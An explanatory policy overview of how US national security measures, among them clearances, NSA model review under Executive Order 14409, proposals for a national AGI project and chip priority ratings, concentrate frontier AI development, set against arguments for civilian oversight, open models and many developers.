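# How national security policy centralises AI development: clearances, oversight bodies and approved institutions

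## What it means for security policy to centralise AI development

Security policy centralises AI development when a government's national security measures reduce the number of organisations or people able to work on the most capable AI systems, or the number of bodies that decide who may. For example, a government can check researchers' backgrounds, ask to examine a model before its public release, refuse contracts to a firm it distrusts, or ask scientists to withhold a result. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, officials took or considered all four steps in 2026.

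The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The organisations that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of learned numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model. This matters for policy because a government can order a company to stop serving a customer, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

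### Why governments treat these models as a security matter

Cyberattack is the first concern in current US policy. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A second concern is that a model might help someone develop a new biological weapon, a danger listed in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a single state-run AI project might work. A third is theft by rivals. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and the research organisation RAND has found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing the weights. Governments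 also want military advantage. In June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discussed press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Security scholars use the term "securitisation" for what happens when security concerns take over a policy area. RUSI defines it as recasting an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some of this attention, but objects that a small group now decides who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

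If the government stays out of AI development, major decisions still rest with a small group of people. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of a few companies already decide, as individuals, whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

### Why companies built the frontier

Frontier AI has a different history from the atomic bomb, which the United States built through a state programme that is often used as a comparison in AI policy. In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were still mostly government machines for scientific research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the computing performance in its dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The leading machine in 2019, Summit at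 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cost about $200 million. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of such machines, but governments report theirs more openly than companies do, so the true shift may well be larger.

Commercial products drove the change. Investors concluded from OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that large models could earn money. Companies used the investment to buy bigger computers and train better models, which drew more customers and more investment. By 2025 Google alone reported over $150 billion a year in capital spending, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI counted as notable that year, Stanford HAI attributes 87 to industry and one to academia.

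By the time governments took a serious security interest in AI, private companies had the experts, the machines and the model weights. A state can gain control over that work without buying or seizing the companies. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) argued that the US government would tighten its control step by step while leaving ownership alone, and sketched thirteen sets of policy levers for doing so, from limits on customers to requirements for staff. The Cairo Review essay makes much the same distinction between control and ownership. Control depends on who has custody of a model, who may use it and who makes the final decision on its release, and a government can acquire a say in all of these without owning any part of the company.

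### Three measures of centralisation

Arguments about centralisation often conflate three quantities: how many organisations can do frontier work, how many people are eligible to join them, and how many bodies decide who is eligible. One of these can rise while another falls.

Suppose a country has four frontier developers. Ten thousand people have the skills to work for them and face no legal bar, and each company decides whom to let in. The government then requires a security clearance for frontier work and puts one office in charge of granting it. To compensate, it opens a secure state data centre where smaller firms can train large models, and two new firms reach the frontier. There are now six developers instead of four, but a single office decides who can work for them, and only 4,000 of those people can get a clearance. If the government had instead merged the four companies into a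 single project with open hiring, there would be only one developer, but the pool of eligible people would be the same size as before.

| | Organisations | Eligible people | Deciding bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 4 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Clearance rule plus state data centre | 6 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Merger with open hiring | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

A minister could say the clearance rule increases competition, and a researcher who lost her job because of it could say it closes the field. Both would be right, because they would be measuring different things.

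Adding more deciding bodies can make it harder for an applicant to be hired if all of them must agree. An applicant has four chances with four companies that can each hire on their own authority, but if four agencies must all approve the hire, any one of them can block it.

Figures for the United States are patchy. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017, with a drop of 80% in the last year alone. Migration has many causes, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole fall to security rules. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices, describes well over a dozen offices with some part in AI security. However,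 a single official, the director of the NSA, determines which models fall under the government's new review process.

### Five points of control

Governments can act on frontier work at five points.

- People. A government can decide who may do the work, by vetting staff, by granting or refusing clearances, or by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, favour vetting according to risk, which would let US companies keep recruiting abroad.
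- Models. Officials can ask to test a model before release, help choose who gets it early, or cut off some of its users afterwards. In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary scheme for the first two and, within days, ordered Anthropic to do the third.
- Contracts and computing power. The state is a large customer, and it can also supply or withhold secure data centres and computing time. A firm that it shuts out may still train frontier models, but it does so without public money or access to classified work.
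- Research findings. A government can classify a result, or ask researchers to delay or withhold it. Control at this point can reach a mathematician who has never worked for a frontier developer.
- Premises. Weights sit on particular machines in particular buildings, and a government can set conditions for guarding them or help companies do so. After an alleged attempt to make a secret recording at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can reach, as DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes developers recruiting former intelligence staff.

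These points overlap in practice. Clearances apply to individuals, but a company whose staff need them will usually need approved premises too.

### Classified information and voluntary arrangements

Classified information is information that a government has formally decided would damage national security if it were disclosed. To see it, a person needs a personnel clearance, which is a government finding that the person may be given information up to a stated level. In the United States, the person must also have a work-related need to know the information. A company needs a facility clearance to hold classified material on its own site.

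Most frontier AI research is a company's trade secret rather than classified information, so the company can share it with anyone, subject mainly to export law and its own contracts. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, notes that the US government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive state work but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

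The rule itself can also be secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the public cannot check where the threshold is set.

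A company must comply with a legal requirement whether or not it agrees, and it can usually contest the requirement in court. The European Union's AI Act is binding in this way. RUSI cites the published articles under which the EU's AI Office may demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The United States also briefly had a binding rule, a 2023 order that required developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. By contrast, participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

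Declining may put a developer at a disadvantage, however. The scheme gives organisations designated "trusted partners" early access to covered models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies are keen to join amid confusion about the programme. RUSI argues that a developer which cooperates may gain an advantage in government procurement, and that one the government has already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think officials expect early access, whatever the order says.

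Much of this evidence is press reporting or inference from incentives, so it is hard to say how much pressure any one company has felt. A reasonable test is what happens to a firm that refuses. If it loses contracts or its place on an approved list, the arrangement works partly like a legal rule, but without a published standard that the firm can cite when it objects.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

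- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report safety tests.
- 2024: A US commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's order.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- February 2026: The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued on 9 March, as Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, records.
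- April 2026: Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos to selected organisations.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409. A memorandum on AI for national security agencies, NSPM-11, followed on 5 June.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models.
- August 2026: The review process took shape with many details still confidential, according to Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.
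- October and November 2026: Anthropic and Google halted AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' sources.
- 2 December 2026: The NSA and US technology firms announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than previously believed.
- 7 December 2026: Reuters reported that the NSA was considering clearances for such research.

### Where the positions part

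Some of the disagreement is about how much centralisation to attribute to security policy and how much to the price of computers, which could narrow the field even without security rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that if costs keep rising, they alone will limit frontier training to a tiny number of developers. The same paper concedes that a joint project of the United States and its allies could still reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

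People also disagree about whether concentrating AI development at fewer sites makes it more secure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks, sooner. The paper leaves open whether it would be more secure overall. It also leaves open whether a single project would give the United States a longer lead over China or prompt China to pool its own efforts and speed up.

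Even if US companies had perfect security, restricting access to their models might not keep the capabilities from rivals. According to RUSI, open-weight models have closed much of the gap on some tests of hacking ability. Countries that lose access to American models may also turn to Chinese ones.

The sharpest disagreement is over power. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes central management and sees the push for it as a familiar reaction to new technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, although its researchers stress their uncertainty. Supporters of concentration have to explain who could overrule the people running such a project, or the officials deciding who may join it, when the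 criteria are secret, while supporters of many developers must say who would stop a company from releasing something dangerous.

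## The case for concentrating frontier work in a few secured places

People who want to concentrate frontier work in a few guarded places agree that today's AI companies are too easy to steal from, but they disagree about how much the state should intervene. Some want one national project under government direction. Others would leave the companies in private hands and put military-grade security around those that build the most dangerous models.

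### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a national project to a wide audience in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human). Fortune (2025) likens his aim to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert American leaders to the Soviet threat. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also advocates the project, calling it the only sane option.

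Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers, not soldiers taking over the laboratories. The government would work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The companies would agree more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge their efforts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing drew on its military bomber work to build the 707 airliner.

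*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, found in May 2026 that the companies had not merged, that Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars and that no president had used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national defence, to create such a project. His deadline has not yet passed, but so far the government has deepened its involvement by reviewing models and restricting their users, not by merging the companies.

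The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners approved the report, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and the highest priority for their supplies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. That is a reason to want to be first, but it gives little guidance on what to do if nobody can control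 the result. A year later, the Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) opened with reform of export controls and sanctions instead.

Harris and Harris (2025) give the fullest plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*. Their company, Gladstone AI, spent twelve months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One operator who toured a data centre worth about $2 billion estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted. Harris and Harris do not insist on a national project, but they argue that the government should start on the security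 work now, because much of it takes years and the country will need it either way.

### Private companies behind military-grade security

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants the security without the merger. Arnold is a political scientist who has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, which makes him an unusual advocate for more of it. He thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary and proposes three levels of control:

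- Developers of low-risk models would face no regulation beyond minimal public disclosure.
- Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for sensitive assets such as model weights.
- Developers of high-risk models would work in data centres that the government audits, with staff whom it has vetted and cleared. The models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets.

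A task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials would decide where to draw the lines, using criteria such as a model's capacity for strategic planning. Federal money would help pay for the protection. Arnold's plan would not necessarily reduce the number of companies, but it would reduce the number of people eligible to work for them and transfer to the government a decision that each company now makes for itself. A single project would also reduce the number of organisations.

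Arnold takes much of his evidence about weak security from Harris and Harris, so his essay adds little independent support for their findings.

### The argument in steps

Both proposals rest on versions of the same argument:

1. Superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first country that controlled it.
2. Rival states are already stealing the work that leads to it.
3. No private company can keep out a determined state attacker on its own.
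4. Companies that are racing one another spend too little on security and safety.
5. The state must therefore limit the places where this work happens, and guard them.

The claim about decisive advantage is the most speculative. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months could settle a war and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Nobody can test these predictions until such systems exist. A government might reasonably spend trillions and accept a higher risk of conflict for a weapon that decisive, but it would need a different justification for a model that is merely very useful to its armed forces. Arnold's plan could still make sense if the claim is exaggerated, because it requires only that some models would be dangerous in a rival's hands.

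Harris and Harris advise the government to assume that China knows every algorithmic secret American AI companies have today. They base this on interviews and a smaller number of public cases. Even if less has been stolen, the companies may be unable to resist a determined attempt. In a chapter on security in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's view that if China made stealing the weights its top priority, it could probably succeed despite an all-out private effort to protect them. This agrees with RAND's finding that companies may need government help.

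Guarded buildings protect model weights better than they protect research insights. RAND points out that an organisation can gather weights in one place and secure them, whereas insights into how to build better models are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Physical security does little to stop this kind of leak, so proposals to secure sites quickly extend to controlling staff. Aschenbrenner, for example, argues that only a few dozen people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely.

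Racing between companies is a collective action problem. Suppose that strict security would slow a company's research by 10%. A company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, so none of them does, and a foreign state steals from them all. If every company adopted it, none would fall behind the others, and the country would keep its lead while its research continued at 90% of the previous speed. Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about safety, saying that a company might want to delay a risky training run for three months, but not if its competitors carried on.

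A law that applied to every company could solve this problem without merging any of them. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly, but he expects a crisis in which the facts change every week, and he thinks regulators could not keep up. He also admits he is not confident a government project would handle the crisis competently.

Theft, weak defences and racing are good reasons to guard the sites, but they do not show that there should be only one project. Supporters of a single project must also argue that private executives should not command such powerful AI. Aschenbrenner does so by asking readers to imagine a chief executive in charge of the nuclear arsenal.

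| Claim | Single national project | Guarded private companies |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is decisive | Needed in full | Needed only in a weaker form: some models are dangerous in a rival's hands |
| Rivals are stealing it | Needed | Needed |
| Companies cannot stop a state alone | Needed | Needed |
| Racing companies underinvest | Needed, along with the claim that regulation would be too slow | Needed, but common rules and public money could correct it |
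| Executives should not command it | Needed | Not needed |

### How a central project would work

Most of the specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run frontier research day to day. The plan therefore leaves development to the existing companies. The Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear non-proliferation, would supervise them and closely monitor security, whether the AI could be controlled, and who was giving the orders.

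The companies would also have to provide most of the money. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They suggest letting investors earn a return on any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, since investors have little reason to fund those.

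The sites would be new and far from cities. Remoteness makes eavesdropping harder and puts fewer bystanders at risk in an attack. Several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could be upgraded to the necessary standard, and tentatively concluded that it could not. Intelligence specialists thought that if the computers were divided among several states, an enemy could too easily attack the cables between them. Harris and Harris also want the United States to have far more computing power for running models than its rivals, so that even if a rival stole a model's weights, the Americans could get more work out of the same model.

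Staff would give up much of their privacy. The project would examine their travel and their relatives' whereabouts, monitor their communications, and sometimes inspect their personal phones and laptops. Deciding whom to admit would be harder. A senior researcher at one leading American company estimated that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, so a citizens-only rule would exclude many of the people the project most needs. Harris and Harris propose expanding a scheme that helps US national laboratories hire foreigners, alongside background checks that are faster and more thorough than the government's.

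All of this protects the project from outsiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) instead considers how to make a centralised project less dangerous to everyone else. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise the work.

Her main proposal is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Technical staff and leaders could each trigger an emergency pause. Before moving to a new stage of development, the project would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that it can proceed safely. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks would not also be assessing them.

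The board can act only on what it knows, so Hastings-Woodhouse sets out three occasions on which technical teams must report to it:

- at regular intervals, for example every quarter;
- whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities;
- whenever "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms, has grown by a set multiple. In the companies' own safety frameworks at the time, that multiple was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind.

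The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, to give leaders some warning. For emergencies, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence begun in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Researchers who disagreed with a decision could dissent formally through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve the dispute.

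Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to remain willing to abandon the race if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely. That would be difficult for a project founded on the belief that a few months could be decisive. Harris and Harris want major decisions to be made fast but to require approval from several leaders, each responsible for a different kind of risk. Their proposal has a similar problem, because a board that believed China was three months behind would be under great pressure to approve the next training run.

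### Ending outside training without nationalisation

A single project would require the government to stop other companies from training frontier models outside it. The government could do this without buying the companies or passing a law against their work. Frontier training needs huge numbers of scarce chips, so controlling who gets them would be enough.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act might allow this. Under the Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence, and can control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. The "DX rating" that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission requested works through the same body of law. It is the higher of two priority ratings, and a supplier must put a DX order ahead of any other order that would delay it.

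Suppose a supplier can deliver 100,000 AI chips in a quarter, and an independent developer has ordered 60,000 of them for its next model. The national project then places a DX order for 90,000. The supplier has to fill that order first, so the developer receives at most 10,000 chips and cannot begin its training run. The developer keeps its shareholders, staff and old machines, and it remains free to train any model it likes, but it cannot get the equipment.

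The priority rating alone would affect only new purchases. A company that already owned a large data centre could continue until its machines became outdated, unless the government also used its claimed power over facilities, which is legally more doubtful. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit such measures, but notes disagreement about whether they are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

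The government might never have to go that far. If the project got chips first, joining it would be the easiest way for a developer to get them, and companies might well merge "voluntarily" in Aschenbrenner's sense. The step-by-step control that Cheng and Katzke predicted could come about this way, since a priority rating, a large contract and a security requirement could each look modest on its own.

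### Whether a visible project would provoke rivals

One of the main objections comes from people who share the security concerns. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They reason that if the technology would be decisive, China could not accept the United States getting it first and would try to disrupt the project, starting with espionage and sabotage and possibly ending with attacks on data centres. They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country holds back because the others could wreck any attempt to pull ahead.

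Secrecy would not solve this. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, appeared on no maps in 1943, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). But a superintelligence project would use so much electricity that everyone Harris and Harris asked thought it would be impossible to hide.

Harris and Harris accept that China would speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project, but they argue that it will do so anyway. In their view, a private company on the verge of superintelligence would look just as threatening to Beijing as a government project, and would be much easier to steal from and sabotage. They add that China is already racing, citing an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. This was about $137 billion at exchange rates, but they value it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

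The reply is partly persuasive, since leaving superintelligence to private companies would not make China relax. But spending on infrastructure is weak evidence of a state programme to build superintelligence, and the plan would add new provocations. Harris and Harris want the United States to delay China's progress, and they maintain that no national project can work without offensive operations from the start. They acknowledge that this risks escalation and argue that conflict is likely anyway, but the operations could still make it more likely.

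In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with the government's present light touch. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours neither and wants an international halt to frontier development. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under the light touch. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low under a national project and high under the light touch. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they illustrate the trade-off. One guarded project would keep dangerous models away from more people but would alarm other governments more.

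Aschenbrenner hopes to calm other governments by having the United States offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that give up their own projects. Harris and Harris found no security professional who took cooperation with China or Russia seriously at present, and they think the technology to verify such a deal is years away. Without verification, China would have to rely on an American promise just when the United States would be most tempted to break it.

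Better security could even make the standoff less stable. Barnett and Scher observe that deterrence by sabotage works only if security is strong enough to keep the models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress and disrupt it. A perfectly guarded site would leave rivals without the reassurance that they could do either. Arnold's plan has the same problem, because a private laboratory with cleared staff, secret methods and military-grade defences might look to Beijing much like a government one.

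## The case for civilian oversight and many developers

On 4 August 2026, White House officials briefed leading AI companies on a framework for reviewing frontier models and told them that the government would not publish it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute both objected. Both oppose control by security agencies, but they want different alternatives. Trahan wants a civilian agency to apply firm rules in public, while Thierer wants very little government review of any kind.

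### Public rules and a civilian agency

Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put frontier AI under civilian oversight. She argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares AI companies with banks, because a bank's outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and its savers need to know that it has to meet strong standards (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*).

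Their case rests partly on the idea that agencies are likely to make mistakes. Suppose an agency tests hacking ability by counting how many known software flaws a model can exploit. One model scores highly only because its training data happened to include the solutions. If the agency publishes its method, the developer or an independent researcher can point out the error and the agency can fix the test. If the method is secret, the developer may learn only that its model is over the threshold.

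Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that classification may already be hiding serious AI mistakes inside government.

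Published criteria also make favouritism harder. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to define that power in law, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

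Informal arrangements can also favour the companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a few last-minute calls derailed the planned signing of an earlier AI order, even though the order claimed no mandatory authority over the industry.

None of this requires the government to publish everything. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said there might be good reasons to classify the test itself but none to hide how the programme works, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). An examination board similarly keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure.

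### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI also wants a civilian evaluator. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which it released in the same week as the executive order, would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier safety. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane also wanted the government to set criteria for when a model should face NSA scrutiny, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

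As Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Security and scientific agencies would lend CAISI people and data, and CAISI would have access to classified computers. The blueprint would also stop federal agencies from buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive uses, as longform.social reports.

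If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Companies could also shape the standard they had to meet, because CAISI would develop some of its most important testing methods with frontier developers and use measurements they supplied.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this design, because the evaluator cannot refuse permission and, according to Lehane, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a close relationship with CAISI. Anthropic published a different plan eight days later. It proposed testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

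Supporters of civilian oversight disagree about whether the civilian body should have a veto. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, welcomed OpenAI's proposal because mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the system from becoming a licensing regime. A civilian agency with the veto Anthropic proposes would run something close to a licensing regime, although a company could use published criteria to challenge a refusal.

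A government could also add powers in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes first requiring companies to notify the government before they train a model above a set amount of computing power. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before training, and eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released. The rules would apply only to the five to ten largest companies. The government could enforce them by denying large concentrations of advanced chips to any company that refused oversight. Civilian regulation would then rely on the same control over chips that a national project could use to shut down its competitors.

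### Whether civilians know enough

The hardest objection to civilian oversight is that the evaluators may lack the classified information they need. Whether a model's hacking method adds to the danger depends partly on what foreign intelligence services can already do. The NSA may know this but be unable to share it without exposing a source. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share with AI companies.

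Supporters can reply that civilian evaluators can work with classified information. CSET describes CAISI and the national laboratories using classified datasets to assess chemical and biological risks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the security agencies, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

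The security agencies' test could also help a civilian regulator. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark for dangerous capability a stronger basis for model review than President Biden's 2023 order.

These replies show that civilian evaluators could get the knowledge, but getting it for every major release would be harder. Khan finds that the necessary clearances and channels between agencies do not yet exist in usable form. Civilian agencies are also easy to weaken. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the Trump administration cut the staff of the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If Congress gave CAISI the job without the people to do it, the NSA would probably end up making the real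 decisions again.

### The case for few gates

Thierer argues that publishing the rules would not fix the main problem. He called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. He generally favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, with targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. In congressional testimony, Thierer offered Congress's light rules for the internet as a model.

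Whether "licensing" is a fair description depends on whether one looks at the June order or at what the government did afterwards. The order's text supports CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, which cited the order as evidence that the administration had little appetite for regulation. Within weeks, however, the government had restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its own, which supports Thierer's view. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme had become involuntary.

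Officials who grant permits have power over whoever needs one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that pre-approval would let a government punish companies it dislikes, and considers the risk especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive work. Publishing the criteria would reduce that risk but not remove it, since officials must still judge whether a model is "safe enough". The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) adds that classified tests could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

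People who favour few approval requirements can still support testing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued in May 2026 that CAISI's voluntary agreements already gave some independent confirmation of companies' safety claims. The dispute is about what happens when a company declines a test or disagrees with the result.

### Open models and small developers

If government does less checking, others have to do more. Competitors are well placed to do it because they understand the technology and profit from exposing a rival's mistakes. Outside researchers have fewer commercial reasons to hide what they find, but they need access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside safety evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*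 (2026).

An open-weight model avoids this problem. A researcher who doubts the developer's claims can download the model, repeat the tests, examine its internal workings and publish the results without asking anyone's permission. This is a strong argument for open models, but they do little to help anyone inspect the leading closed ones. The weights also reveal little about a company's training data or about any more capable model it has kept for itself.

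Having many developers also keeps a country from relying on one organisation. If the only project adopts a faulty training method, everyone who uses its model inherits the fault, and if one office controls all the work, nobody else can try a good idea it rejects. One theft, bad decision or broken system does less damage when there are several independent developers and many people hold copies of open models.

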